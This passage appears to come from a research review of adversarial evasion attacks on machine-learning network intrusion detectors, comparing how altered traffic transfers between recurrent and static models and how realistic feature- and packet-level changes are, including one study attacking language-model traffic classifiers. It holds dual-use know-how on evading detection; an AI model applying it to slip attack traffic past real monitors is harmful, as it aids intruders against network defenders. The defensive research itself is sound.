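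Longari and colleagues used six detectors. Four were recurrent predictors, two LSTMs and two GRUs, which read 39 messages, forecast the next one, and treated a large forecasting error as a sign of attack. The fifth checked one message at a time and had no memory. The sixth was an autoencoder built from LSTM layers. It compressed and reconstructed blocks of 40 messages, and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. The attacks used three gradient methods adapted from image work and altered only the attacker's own messages. Each altered message then became part of the history that the predictors used to judge the next one.

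With full access to the model, the attacks lowered the detection rate of the recurrent predictors by 21 to 24 percentage points on average, and that of the memoryless detector by 21. Memory seems to have helped a little, as the simplified detector would suggest, but these averages don't show it because they include two kinds of replay attack, in which the attacker resends genuine messages at the wrong moment. The memoryless detector caught almost none of those to begin with, so its detection rate on them could hardly fall. On the other five kinds of attack, its rate fell by about 29 points, and that of the recurrent predictors fell by 20 to 24. The larger benefit of memory was that it let the recurrent models detect replays.

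The autoencoder lost only about 5 points. Recurrence alone cannot explain that, since the predictors are recurrent too. Longari and colleagues found that changes that moved a message closer to the previous one often fooled the predictors. The autoencoder gave recent messages less weight, and its blocks did not overlap. It was also the most complex of the six, and the gradient methods often failed to find a suitable change for it. Suitable changes may still exist, so the small loss is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

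In several successful attacks, the altered message was almost identical to what the car would have sent anyway, so it evaded detection but no longer had any effect. Losses were also much smaller when the attacker had to work from a surrogate model.

### Knowing the whole sequence

These results mean that memory gives little protection against an attacker who can compute through the whole sequence. That requires the model's weights and the sequence, but on a live network the attacker has to act before the sequence is complete.

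*NetGuise* (2026) separates the two requirements. It alters encrypted traffic packet by packet to mislead classifiers that identify the traffic from the first packets of a connection. In its main experiments, the method has access to the full window before choosing any change, which *NetGuise* treats as an upper bound. The classifiers were often easy to mislead in that setting, even when they were very accurate on unaltered traffic. Choosing each change from past packets alone was much harder, and the results depended on the network environment.

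Messages in a car follow one another too quickly for an attacker to compute changes between them, so Longari and colleagues tested whether altered sequences computed in advance would still work at another moment. They took sequences that had completely evaded a recurrent predictor and looked for other points in the traffic where the preceding messages were similar. The predictor and the altered sequence stayed the same, and only the history differed. Two of the twelve kinds of message they examined have values that change very slowly. For these, there were many similar points, and the sequences worked 95% of the time, with an average of 38 preceding messages identical to the original ones. For the other ten kinds, suitable points were rare, and the few successes needed more than 37 matching messages on average.

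## Why do altered flows lose their effect on a different recurrent model?

An attacker who lacks the detector's weights has to alter flows on a surrogate and hope that the real detector responds the same way. When Liu and colleagues used PGD to alter denial-of-service traffic, the flows evaded detection 23% to 92% of the time, depending on which recurrent model they were crafted on and which one they attacked. They attribute the failures to memory, since a surrogate and a target can retain different information from the same past traffic. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen, but their experiments don't isolate memory as the cause, and attacks also lose much of their effect when transferred between detectors without memory.

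### How memory could weaken an attack

One of three reasons is that a recurrent detector's classification of a flow depends on the flows before it, and a per-sample attack does not account for this dependence.

A surrogate trained on different data also learns to retain the past differently. The simplified detector used earlier, here the target, keeps 0.8 of its previous state and raises an alert when its state exceeds 0.5. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has the same threshold but keeps only 0.3. Earlier traffic has left both states at 0.5, and the attacker alters the next flow until it scores 0.3. The surrogate's state becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.45, so it raises no alert. The target's state becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.70, so it does. The attack fails even though the attacker accounted for earlier traffic, because the surrogate gave that traffic too little weight.

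Altered flows in the same window also affect one another. If the surrogate retains too little of its past state, the gap between its state and the target's grows along the window. Suppose the attacker sends six flows after a quiet history, each altered to score 0.35. The surrogate's state rises to 0.455 at the second flow and stays just below 0.5 through the sixth, so all six pass. The target's state reaches 0.63 at the second flow and 1.29 at the sixth, so only the first flow passes.

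An attacker can account for the history and the interference by computing the changes through the whole window, as in the white-box attacks described earlier. The difference in retention is harder to account for because the attacker can't observe how the target retains the past. If this explanation is right, that difference should cause most of the loss of effect when a well-computed attack transfers to the target.

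Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference in retention, meaning how long an input's effect lasts in a model, with a figure comparing two models, one trained on half of the data and one on all of it. The models' weights are distributed differently, but that doesn't necessarily mean they behave differently. The study does not include the more direct test of measuring retention in each model. Liu and colleagues' attack, TEAM, tries to compensate for the difference.

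### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used two datasets: NSL-KDD, which has 125,973 training records, and CIC-IDS2017, which they divided into about 1.8 million flows for training and 340,000 for testing. On each dataset they trained a vanilla RNN, an LSTM and a GRU as targets on the whole training set, and the same three kinds of model as surrogates on half of it. The models read windows of eight flows. The attacks altered only the first six flows in each window because Liu and colleagues also wanted to measure the effect on later traffic.

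Liu and colleagues compared TEAM with four existing attacks: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, IDSGAN, and a saliency-based method called J-Attack. All of them could alter only features that the researchers judged unnecessary for the traffic to work. An attack succeeded only if the target labelled the altered flow normal, so a probe mistaken for a denial-of-service attack counted as a failure.

Each attack had three possible surrogates and three possible targets, making nine pairings. The study calls a pairing "white-box" when the surrogate and the target have the same architecture. This is looser than the usual meaning, because the surrogate still has its own weights, learned from half of the data. All nine pairings therefore test transfer. The study does not report success rates on the surrogates themselves, so it does not show how effective an attack was before transfer or how much of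 its effect it lost.

### Denial-of-service traffic in NSL-KDD

The table gives the share of denial-of-service traffic that each target labelled normal. The first row is the miss rate, for unaltered traffic.

| Attack | Crafted on | Vanilla RNN | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.86% | 23.74% | 21.7% |
| PGD | Vanilla RNN | 26.2% | 52.77% | 22.63% |
| PGD | LSTM | 92.34% | 72.51% | 87.01% |
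| PGD | GRU | 87.01% | 77.59% | 81.33% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Vanilla RNN | 97.31% | 34.51% | 89.53% |
| Carlini-Wagner | LSTM | 91.23% | 37.33% | 87.44% |
| Carlini-Wagner | GRU | 53% | 25.03% | 50.94% |
| IDSGAN | Vanilla RNN | 76.82% | 73.51% | 60.15% |
| IDSGAN | LSTM | 29.45% | 17.2% | 18.41% |
| IDSGAN | GRU | 59.99% | 30.84% | 23.17% |
| J-Attack | Any of the three | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |

Some of these attacks had almost no effect. PGD crafted on the vanilla RNN evaded the GRU 22.63% of the time, but the GRU already missed 21.7% of the unaltered traffic. PGD crafted on the LSTM evaded the same GRU 87.01% of the time.

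J-Attack made traffic easier for the vanilla RNN and the GRU to detect. Both missed more than a fifth of the unaltered traffic but caught all of the altered traffic. In one of the tests on car traffic by Longari and colleagues, a GRU's detection rate also rose, by 15 percentage points, when messages were altered using the memoryless detector.

J-Attack's figures are also the same whichever surrogate it used. Either its changes did not depend on the surrogate or the table repeats one set of results, so the figures are not evidence about transfer between architectures. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness to the surrogate's different memory, the small number of statistical features in NSL-KDD, and the limits they placed on which features the attack could alter. The last two reasons would also apply to a static detector.

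The attacks did no better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, which suggests that a mismatch between recurrent models is not the main problem. PGD averaged 60% in the three pairings with the same architecture and 70% in the six with different ones. Carlini-Wagner averaged 62% and 63%, and IDSGAN 39% and 45%.

The choice of surrogate mattered much more. PGD averaged 34% when crafted on the vanilla RNN and more than 80% when crafted on either gated model. Carlini-Wagner tended the other way, with 74% from the vanilla RNN and 43% from the GRU. PGD examples crafted on the vanilla RNN also failed against the other vanilla RNN, at 26.2%, barely above the miss rate, so they may have been weak even before transfer.

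In the simplified detector, a difference in retention hurts transfer in only one direction. Flows altered to pass a surrogate that forgets quickly can fail against a target that retains information for longer, but flows altered to pass the model with the longer memory will also pass the other one. Vanilla RNNs usually forget faster than gated models, so flows crafted on a vanilla RNN should do badly against a GRU, and flows crafted on a GRU should do well against a vanilla RNN. PGD fits this pattern, at 22.63% from vanilla RNN to GRU and 87.01% from GRU to vanilla RNN. Carlini-Wagner does not, at 89.53% and 53% respectively. This doesn't refute the explanation, because real models are more complicated than the simplified detector, but a difference in retention cannot explain both results in any simple way.

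### Probes and rarer attacks

In the same dataset, IDSGAN almost never hid probes when Liu and colleagues trained it with the GRU surrogate. The three targets missed 18% to 40% of the unaltered probes but labelled only 0.71% to 3.36% of the altered ones normal. They labelled most of the altered probes denial of service. Liu and colleagues suggest that the influence of earlier flows pushed the altered probes too far, past the region that counts as normal and into that of another attack. This is some of the better evidence for their account, because the alterations did change the labels, but to another attack rather than to normal. However, a static classifier with several attack labels could make the same mistake, and Liu and colleagues did not test one.

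The study combines remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks, and its figures for them are close to useless as evidence of success or failure. The vanilla RNN missed 91.29% of this traffic when it was unaltered, the LSTM 95.76% and the GRU 91.09%. PGD's highest evasion rate, 99.72%, was therefore about eight points above the rate for unaltered traffic. Carlini-Wagner examples crafted on the vanilla RNN evaded the GRU 69.19% of the time, which is less often than unaltered traffic did.

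Liu and colleagues attribute PGD's high rates on these attacks and on probes partly to weaker links between successive records. These links may well be weaker, but for the rarer attacks the high miss rates already explain most of the result.

### Much better transfer on CIC-IDS2017

On the newer dataset, the existing attacks usually worked. On denial-of-service traffic, the lowest success rate for any of the four attacks in any pairing was 80.09%, for PGD against the vanilla RNN, and most were above 95%. The targets had missed only 24.09% (vanilla RNN), 9.41% (LSTM) and 2.72% (GRU) of the unaltered traffic, so most of this success came from the attacks.

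The gated models were often easier to fool than the vanilla RNN. Liu and colleagues crafted Carlini-Wagner examples on a vanilla RNN for port scans and for distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood one victim. Against another vanilla RNN, 33.92% of the altered port scans and 40.08% of the altered floods succeeded. Against the two gated models, the LSTM and the GRU, more than 99% of both succeeded. The target models missed less than 10% of the unaltered port scans and less than 1% of the unaltered floods, so the attack transferred much better to a different architecture than to the same one.

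Liu and colleagues think the gates explain this. An LSTM or a GRU can limit how much the past influences the present, so the history disturbs an altered flow less. On this account, memory makes transfer harder, and the vanilla RNN is harder to fool because it controls its memory poorly. But in the NSL-KDD results above, the vanilla RNN was the easiest target for Carlini-Wagner and the LSTM was the hardest with every surrogate, so the gates cannot easily explain both sets of results.

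Liu and colleagues' account of PGD has a similar problem. PGD takes small steps, so its examples tend to stop near the boundary between normal and attack. They cite this as a reason why a difference between the models does little harm on NSL-KDD's probes and rarer attacks, but as the reason why such a difference easily disturbs the examples on CIC-IDS2017. Both explanations could be right, but Liu and colleagues don't say why the effect differs.

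Liu and colleagues expected altered flows to suffer more from mismatched memory in floods and port scans than in password guessing and web attacks, because successive flows are more closely related in the first two. The vanilla RNN results don't support this once the miss rate on unaltered traffic is subtracted. PGD crafted on another vanilla RNN evaded the target 52.93% of the time for port scans and 88.54% for web attacks, but the target had already missed 0.5% of the unaltered port scans and 75.93% of the unaltered web attacks. The attack therefore added 52 percentage points for port scans and only 13 for web attacks. For password guessing, it added almost nothing, with a success rate of 77.47% against a miss rate of 77.46%. These differences don't prove the opposite of what Liu and colleagues expected, because an attack has less to gain where the miss rate is already high.

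Liu and colleagues also give a simpler reason that the existing attacks did better on CIC-IDS2017 than on NSL-KDD. CIC-IDS2017 has 78 features, many of them statistics that an attacker can change without affecting what the traffic does, while NSL-KDD has 41 features and fewer such statistics. This explanation resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about images and doesn't depend on the model's memory.

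### What the experiment cannot separate

Liu and colleagues shuffled the flows in the half of CIC-IDS2017 on which they trained the surrogates. Using past flows does little to help a model trained on shuffled data, since neighbouring flows in its windows are mostly unrelated, but it can help a target trained on traffic in its original order. The shuffling therefore builds in the difference in retention that the study sets out to demonstrate. It is also unrealistic, because the study assumes an attacker who gathers data by watching the network and would therefore see the flows in order.

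The existing attacks did better on this dataset than on NSL-KDD, for which the study mentions no shuffling. If a mismatch in time order were the main obstacle to transfer, the shuffled surrogates should have produced the weakest attacks. The two datasets differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, though. A surrogate trained on the same flows in their original order would have settled the question.

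In one respect the design makes transfer too easy, because an attacker outside the network would seldom have a surrogate that shares the target's window length and some of its training data.

It is also unclear how much the three parts of the explanation apply to each existing attack. IDSGAN's two networks are static, and it uses the recurrent surrogate only to label records, so it can't account for history. PGD and Carlini-Wagner need the surrogate's gradient, which would account for history and for interference between altered flows if taken through the whole window, but for neither if taken one flow at a time. Liu and colleagues don't say which they did.

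Some of the figures in the tables look doubtful. For port scans, PGD and Carlini-Wagner have exactly the same success rates against all three targets whether the surrogate was an LSTM or a GRU. On NSL-KDD, the success rates for PGD crafted on the LSTM are identical for denial of service and for the rarer attacks against two of the three targets, although the miss rates differ greatly. The LSTM's own miss rate on probes is 18.38% in the main comparison and 27.27% in a follow-up test. At least some of these are probably copying errors. The study also reports only one figure for each pairing, with no range over repeated training runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

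The most serious gap is the lack of a static detector for comparison. The closest substitute is IDSGAN's original tests, where its success rate on NSL-KDD's denial-of-service traffic was above 98%. Against recurrent detectors the rate fell to between 17% and 77%. This drop can't be confidently attributed to the recurrent detectors' memory, because the generators were also trained differently. The original generator learned by submitting records to the detector it was attacking, whereas Liu and colleagues' generator learned from a surrogate. The drop could come from the change of attacker, the change of detector or both.

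### Transfer between detectors without memory

Longari and colleagues made the comparison missing here in their study of car networks. They tested attackers who knew the target model and attackers who had to use a surrogate. Some of the latter had the target's training data and a surrogate of a different design. Others had separate recordings from the same vehicle, and their surrogates included models of the target's design.

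With the most effective method, the detection rate fell by 30.9 percentage points on average when the attacker knew the model. It fell by 10.4 points when the attacker used a surrogate, with or without the target's training data. Longari and colleagues conclude that access to the training data is hardly better than no information. This makes it less likely that transfer fails because the surrogate learned from less data or different data.

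Their detectors show the effect of memory more directly when the surrogate has the same design as the target but different training data. The table gives the drop in detection rate, in percentage points, under one multi-step gradient method. For the LSTM and the GRU, it uses the smaller of the two versions they tested.

| False messages | Detector | Attacker knows the model | Surrogate of the same design |
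|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | Memoryless | 49.0 | 7.2 |
| Random values | LSTM | 22.8 | 2.3 |
| Random values | GRU | 20.6 | 2.3 |
| Gradual change to a false value | Memoryless | 35.7 | 7.9 |
| Gradual change to a false value | LSTM | 46.3 | 13.2 |
| Gradual change to a false value | GRU | 47.8 | 9.3 |
| Gradual change to zero | Memoryless | 43.7 | 43.1 |
| Gradual change to zero | LSTM | 34.7 | 35.1 |
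| Gradual change to zero | GRU | 33.1 | 36.7 |

For random values, the attack lost about 85% of its effect on the memoryless detector and about 90% on the recurrent ones. For a gradual change to a false value, it lost 78% on the memoryless detector, 71% on the LSTM and 81% on the GRU. The memoryless detector was about as hard to attack through a surrogate as the recurrent ones.

When the false value was zero, the attack lost almost none of its effect on any of the three. Longari and colleagues do not explain this result, which conflicts with their general conclusion that sharing a design brings no noticeable advantage when the training data differ. A car's messages are very different from internet flows, and the evidence comes from a few small models, but this is the fairest available comparison, and it gives no sign that memory makes transfer harder.

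Transfer between static detectors of ordinary network traffic is also uneven. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, crafted eight attacks on a static neural network and tested them on that model and 14 other static models, such as decision trees and linear classifiers. All of the models were trained on the same records, which came from several networks and covered twenty kinds of attack. Three gradient methods, PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, transferred well, with median success rates of 82% to 88%. Two other attacks averaged about 50%. A saliency-based attack and one version of Carlini-Wagner had the lowest medians.

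Even similar models could respond very differently. Alatawi's detection rates imply that, across all eight attacks, the altered records evaded the surrogate about 82% of the time, but evaded another static neural network, with one hidden layer instead of two, only about 32% of the time. Both networks had missed less than a tenth of the unaltered attacks. Alatawi changed the processed numbers directly, so the altered records need not correspond to real traffic, but this matters less for comparing models because every model received the same records.

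A related saliency-based method also transferred poorly between static detectors, so J-Attack's poor results against recurrent detectors may be due to the saliency-based approach rather than to recurrence. PGD was among the most transferable attacks between static detectors, so recurrence may help explain why it transferred so badly on NSL-KDD when crafted on a vanilla RNN. But PGD transferred well from the LSTM and the GRU, which suggests that the problem was specific to the vanilla RNN as a surrogate.

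### Speech recognition and malware

Research on speech recognition provides the strongest independent reason to think that recurrence matters. Attacks in that field are usually targeted, meaning that they try to make a system transcribe a recording as a sentence the attacker has chosen. Abdullah and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, investigated why such attacks rarely work on a second system. They identified six factors that affect transfer. Two of these, the use of a recurrent network and the length of the sequence, have counterparts in intrusion detection. The other four are the type of input, a standard way of turning sound into features, the type of output and the size of the vocabulary.

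The comparison with speech systems is limited because they choose among a huge number of possible sentences, while an intrusion detector chooses among a handful of labels. An attacker who needs one exact sentence therefore has far less room for error than one who needs the label "normal".

Speech research also shows that a small mismatch between models can stop a targeted attack. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that, in earlier work on the recogniser DeepSpeech2, such attacks failed to transfer even between two copies that differed only in the random starting point of their training. If the same were true of intrusion detectors, a surrogate trained on half of the data would fail for reasons unrelated to the amount or order of that data. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues would have had to train a second model on all of the data and attack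 one copy with examples crafted on the other.

In malware detection, altered inputs have kept their effect on different recurrent models. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack...* (2017) describes an attack on classifiers that read the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system and decide whether the program is malicious. Sequences altered to fool a GRU surrogate were also highly effective against other kinds of recurrent network, and they fooled static neural networks and older methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The attack was designed for recurrent models, so its success does not show that a per-sample attack would transfer equally well. But it is evidence against the idea that a difference between two recurrent architectures is enough to defeat an attack.

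## Which parts of a traffic sequence can an attacker change?

An attacker controls the number, size and timing of the packets they send. The victim controls the replies, the network adds its own delays, and the monitoring software computes the flow's features from the resulting traffic. Most of the experiments described so far skip this process and use feature-level attacks, which change some of the numbers in a table of finished features and give the table back to the detector. A packet-level attack produces actual altered packets, and the detector's own software computes the features from them. Success in a feature-level attack doesn't guarantee success in a packet-level one.

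### Turning altered numbers back into packets

Suppose an attacker sends ten packets of 100 bytes each over two seconds. The record for the attacker's side of the connection gives a packet count of 10, a total of 1,000 bytes, an average size of 100 bytes and a rate of 500 bytes per second. A feature-level attack might change only the average, raising it to 120 bytes to hide the connection from the detector. But ten packets that average 120 bytes can't total 1,000. If the attacker padded every packet to 120 bytes, the total would rise to 1,200 bytes and the rate to 600 bytes per second, and either change could make the detector more likely to flag the connection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) lists these side effects among the obstacles to packet-level attacks. The attacker must also keep the connection working,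 keep the attack harmful and work backwards from the desired features to packets that would produce them.

Sharon, Berend and colleagues (2021) point out in *TANTRA*, a packet-level study of timing, that many features are averages and standard deviations, which are very hard to convert back into packets after an attacker changes them. Many sequences of packets have the same average size, but an altered combination of averages, deviations and totals may match no sequence.

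Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how often this kind of conflict arises. Zaro altered attack records from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and checked eight arithmetic rules relating features, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered flow obeyed all eight. After the alterations, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke a rule, depending on the attack method and the size of the changes. Even the smallest changes broke rules in about three quarters of the flows.

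An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if its features are arithmetically consistent, because the victim's replies determine part of it. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts features into three groups. Directly controllable features depend only on the attacker's end of the connection, such as the number of bytes the attacker sends. Indirectly controllable features summarise many flows, such as the rate of connections to a service, so the attacker can shift them only by changing behaviour across those flows. Uncontrollable features, such as the size of the replies, depend on the victim, the network or the monitoring software. Li counts 20 of NSL-KDD's 41 features as directly controllable, 9 as indirectly controllable and 12 as uncontrollable. For 41 features of UNSW-NB15, the counts are 15, 11 and 15.

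Researchers disagree about which features belong in which group. Zaro treats 42 of 82 features as controllable, including totals for the whole connection that depend partly on the victim's replies, whereas Li would hold many of those fixed. Li lets the attacker change the TCP flags that the sender sets, while Zaro leaves all flags alone. Li also counts the protocol as directly controllable in one dataset, although an attacker often can't change it without harming the attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses the same three groups, with the caveat that a record can satisfy their constraints and still match no real packets.

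### Rules for changing packets

Detectors that read one packet per time step avoid some of these problems because their input contains no totals or averages. Hartl and colleagues let the attacker change only two of their detector's input features, packet length and the time since the previous packet, because changing others, such as flags, could violate the protocol and break the connection. Three further rules keep the altered flow valid.

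The attacker can change only the packets they send. The victim's machine produces the rest, and the attacker cannot control their length or timing. Hartl and colleagues make an exception for botnet and backdoor traffic, where the attacker controls the machines at both ends.

An attacker can add bytes to a packet but can't shrink it, because a shorter packet carries less information and might no longer deliver everything the attack needs.

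Hartl and colleagues did not let the attacker shorten any gap between packets. Data takes time to cross a network, and a sender often has to wait for a reply before continuing, so a shorter gap could require packets to travel faster than is physically possible. Some gaps could safely be shorter, for example where the attacker's program was pausing, but Hartl and colleagues thought it too complex to work out which ones.

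Together these rules let the attacker only send bigger packets and wait longer, yet the white-box attacks on this detector still succeeded about 80% of the time. The rules restrict timing more tightly than content. Extra bytes must go where the receiving program will ignore them, and a longer request may draw a different reply, but the experiments left the victim's packets as the datasets recorded them. Still, a list of packet lengths and gaps is much closer to a set of instructions for sending traffic than an altered flow record is.

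### Features that the attack needs

Studies that alter flow records usually rely on a different safeguard. In IDSGAN, Lin and colleagues divide the features into functional ones, which the attack needs to work, and non-functional ones, which it doesn't. The division depends on the category of attack, and their generator may change only the non-functional features.

The features in NSL-KDD fall into four sets, which describe the connection itself, its content, the connections of the past two seconds, and the past 100 connections. Lin and colleagues treat the first set as functional, and so hold it fixed, for every attack category. For denial of service, they also hold the two-second statistics fixed, which makes sense because a flood works by sending a lot of traffic quickly. The generator fills in the remaining features. Lin and colleagues clip values to the normal range and round yes-or-no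 features to 0 or 1, but they don't check that the new values are consistent with one another.

Liu and colleagues use the same division into functional and non-functional features for TEAM, their attack on recurrent detectors. They found no clear published division for CIC-IDS2017, so they made one from the dataset's documentation and the nature of each attack. They classed flags as functional because a mistaken flag can close or reset a connection early. They admit they may have missed some features that an attacker could safely change, but argue that an attack that succeeds with fewer features is more convincing. Since TEAM changes only non-functional features, they conclude that the traffic will keep its original function without further constraints on the attack.

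That conclusion doesn't follow, because the division separates features only by whether the attack depends on them. The attacker may be unable to set a feature even if the attack doesn't need it. Some of the features that Liu and colleagues allow TEAM to change describe packets that the victim sends back. The attacker might influence those packets by sending different requests, but that would also change other entries in the record.

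The new values may also be inconsistent with one another. For some attacks, TEAM can change both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 10 bytes requires a variance of 100. TEAM's generator produces the two separately, and its training rewards only the label "normal", so it could pair a standard deviation of 10 with a variance of 250.

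IDSGAN changes counts of past connections, which raises the same difficulty across several records. A real attacker could change such a count only by sending different connections, and each of those would have its own effect on a recurrent detector's hidden state.

The division therefore doesn't guarantee that the altered traffic could exist. Some of TEAM's records may well correspond to possible packets, but Liu and colleagues did not try to build any. TEAM's success rates measure how often recurrent detectors mislabel the altered records, whether or not an attacker could send matching traffic.

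### How much realism lowers success

How much realistic constraints weaken attacks depends on how researchers apply them. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks against a static neural network on NSL-KDD, then discarded the impossible results. A TCP record, for example, had to have a service and a flag that can occur with TCP, and could not also be marked as UDP. Up to 80.3% of the records altered by a single attack were invalid. Removing the invalid records reduced severity, the paper's measure of damage to the detector, by between 52% and nearly 100% for most of the attacks.

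Crafting records on more complex models, including two that combined convolutional and LSTM layers, generally produced fewer valid records than crafting them on the simple network. Memory is unlikely to be the main reason, because the convolutional network without an LSTM produced no valid records for four of the attacks.

Zaro got a different result by repairing inconsistent records instead of discarding them. After every step, the attacks recalculated the linked features so that all eight arithmetic rules held, and then continued. The table shows how much of the altered attack traffic each detector still caught under the largest changes. Zaro treats changes of this size as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

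| Detector | Links ignored | Links enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost, also built from decision trees | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 66.7% | 65.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Under smaller changes, the convolutional network's worst result improved from 90.9% to 94.3% when the links were enforced, while the transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%. So the attacks didn't depend on impossible records, although most of the altered records had been impossible.

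The two results are compatible. Grini and colleagues let the attacks change any feature and then discarded the invalid examples, without giving the attacks a chance to replace them with valid ones. Zaro limited the attack to controllable features from the start, and the attack could adjust to the rules as it ran. Filtering afterwards therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could do, while ignoring the rules often overstates it. Zaro also acknowledges that satisfying eight equations does not prove that matching packets exist.

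Li's study shows that an attack's success can depend on whether it keeps counts as whole numbers. The study tested language models that classify flow records presented as text. Li trained a tree-based surrogate, computed changes to only the directly controllable features, and passed the altered records to the language models. Across five datasets, the models mislabelled an average of 39% to 78% of the altered attack records. Many of the features are counts, such as numbers of packets, but the method could give them fractional values. When Li rounded them to whole numbers on NSL-KDD, the success rate didn't measurably change for the smallest alterations, fell by 3.6% for slightly larger ones and fell by 22% to 26% for the large ones.

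That drop comes from one basic rule. Li didn't enforce the arithmetic links between features or check that the attack would still work. Li also didn't run the same attack without the controllability limits, so the study can't show how much those limits reduce success. Stricter rules don't always produce valid traffic either. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) reports that in an earlier study, 25% of the samples altered by a constrained version of Carlini and Wagner's attack still failed to resemble valid traffic.

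Neither Zaro nor Li attacked a recurrent detector, but limits on what an attacker can change may weaken attacks on both recurrent and static detectors. If an attack on an LSTM fails, it may not be because of the LSTM's memory.

### Delays and extra traffic shift the sequence

A sequence may be impossible even if every altered record in it is possible by itself. In the simplified detector, which keeps 0.8 of its previous state and raises an alert above 0.5, two attack flows that each scored 0.25 passed because the state went only to 0.25 and then 0.45. If another user's ordinary connection, with a score of 0.2, arrives between them, the state goes to 0.25, then 0.40, then 0.57, and the second attack flow triggers an alert even though the attacker's flows haven't changed. If the detector kept a separate sequence for each pair of hosts, the other user's connection would matter only if it involved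 the same two hosts.

The attacker's own changes can also rearrange a sequence. If an attacker slows a connection down, a detector that waits for complete flow records will receive its record later. Other flows' records may then arrive first, which changes what the detector has seen before each of them. An extra connection moves every later one back a step, and in a detector with fixed windows it can push the last flow of a window into the next. An extra packet likewise moves the later packets in its flow back a step. Delaying one packet is less disruptive, because a detector like that of Hartl and colleagues takes the gaps between packets as input, and the later gaps can stay the same.

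Feature-level experiments usually hold all of this fixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the altered records always filled the first six places in a window. An attacker on a live network would rarely know where the detector starts a window or whose flows fill the other places. An attacker who knows roughly how long the window is, as Liu and colleagues assume, still can't tell from that alone where a particular flow falls in it, and a change that works in the third place may fail in the seventh.

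Detectors without memory can also be sensitive to window boundaries if they compute statistics over fixed periods of time. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studied three such detectors on industrial network data. Changing the timing of packets changed which window counted them, which altered the features even though the packets' content stayed the same. This lowered detection for flows with enough packets to spread differently across windows, but made almost no difference to other kinds of attack. A feature-level test that never recomputes the windows would miss this effect.

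Packet-level methods recompute the features from the altered packets, which keeps the features arithmetically consistent. But possible traffic can still be unusual, or too slow for the attack to achieve much. *PLAA* (2026), a packet-level study, followed rules meant to ensure that its altered traffic could exist, and still needed to measure how far that traffic differed from the original attack in packet length, timing and rate.

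### Changing only the timing

TANTRA, an attack by Sharon and colleagues, avoids most of the consistency problem by changing only when packets are sent, not what they contain. The attacker trains an LSTM on normal traffic from the target network to predict the gap before the next packet, then spaces the attack's packets according to those predictions so that their timing resembles normal traffic. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, but must be able to observe normal traffic on the target network and send traffic into it.

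The TANTRA paper reports an average evasion rate of 99.99% for eight attacks and three detectors, none of them recurrent. The detectors were an autoencoder, KitNET, which combines many small autoencoders, and an isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. The only recurrent network in the study was the attacker's. All three detectors learned from normal traffic alone and flagged whatever looked unusual, which makes them a natural target for an attack that imitates normal timing. A recurrent detector trained on labelled attacks might rely more on packet sizes, flags and direction, which TANTRA leaves unchanged.

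The detectors were also weak to begin with. On average they caught 61% of the unaltered attack traffic, and the isolation forest caught less than 2% of it in two of the eight attacks. The first version of TANTRA cut average detection to 2.06%, and a tuned version cut it further. Sharon and colleagues published results for the tuned version on only nine of the 24 pairings of attack and detector, where average detection was 0.10%. The effect is very large, but the published evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 99.99%.

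Most of these tests used recorded traffic. Sharon and colleagues rewrote the packets' timestamps, recomputed the features and ran the detectors on the result. This is more realistic than editing features, but recorded traffic doesn't respond to the changes. If an attacker delays a request on a live network, the reply comes later, and the next request may have to wait for it. Sharon and colleagues suggest that this explains why, before they tuned the method, the autoencoder still caught 10% of one flood, an attack with several phases that depend on replies.

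In one live test, a proxy sent the packets of a man-in-the-middle attack (where the attacker sits between two communicating machines) to a network protected by KitNET. The proxy adjusted the timing as the network responded. KitNET's suspicion score rose slightly partway through, possibly because of network delays, but stayed below the alert threshold.

Changing only the timing of packets can also weaken an attack. Sharon and colleagues argue that TANTRA preserves each attack's function because it alters only the timestamps. That is plausible for a man-in-the-middle attack, but a flood depends on its speed and may no longer overwhelm its target at the pace of ordinary traffic. Lin and colleagues hold the two-second statistics fixed for this category of attack, and Liu and colleagues exclude time intervals from the features that TEAM is allowed to change in denial-of-service traffic. Sharon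 and colleagues did not test a flood live or measure how much damage the slowed versions would still do.

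## What attacks have been adapted to sequences, and how well do they work?

Since 2019, several research groups have designed attacks that take a detector's memory into account. Some change how the surrogate model weighs past traffic, or alter some flows so that the detector misses other, unaltered ones. Others keep a forecasting detector's prediction errors small over long periods, or insert extra packets into the sequence. Most of these attacks work very well in their own tests, but the attacker in those tests has information or control that an intruder on a live network may not have.

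### TEAM's surrogate

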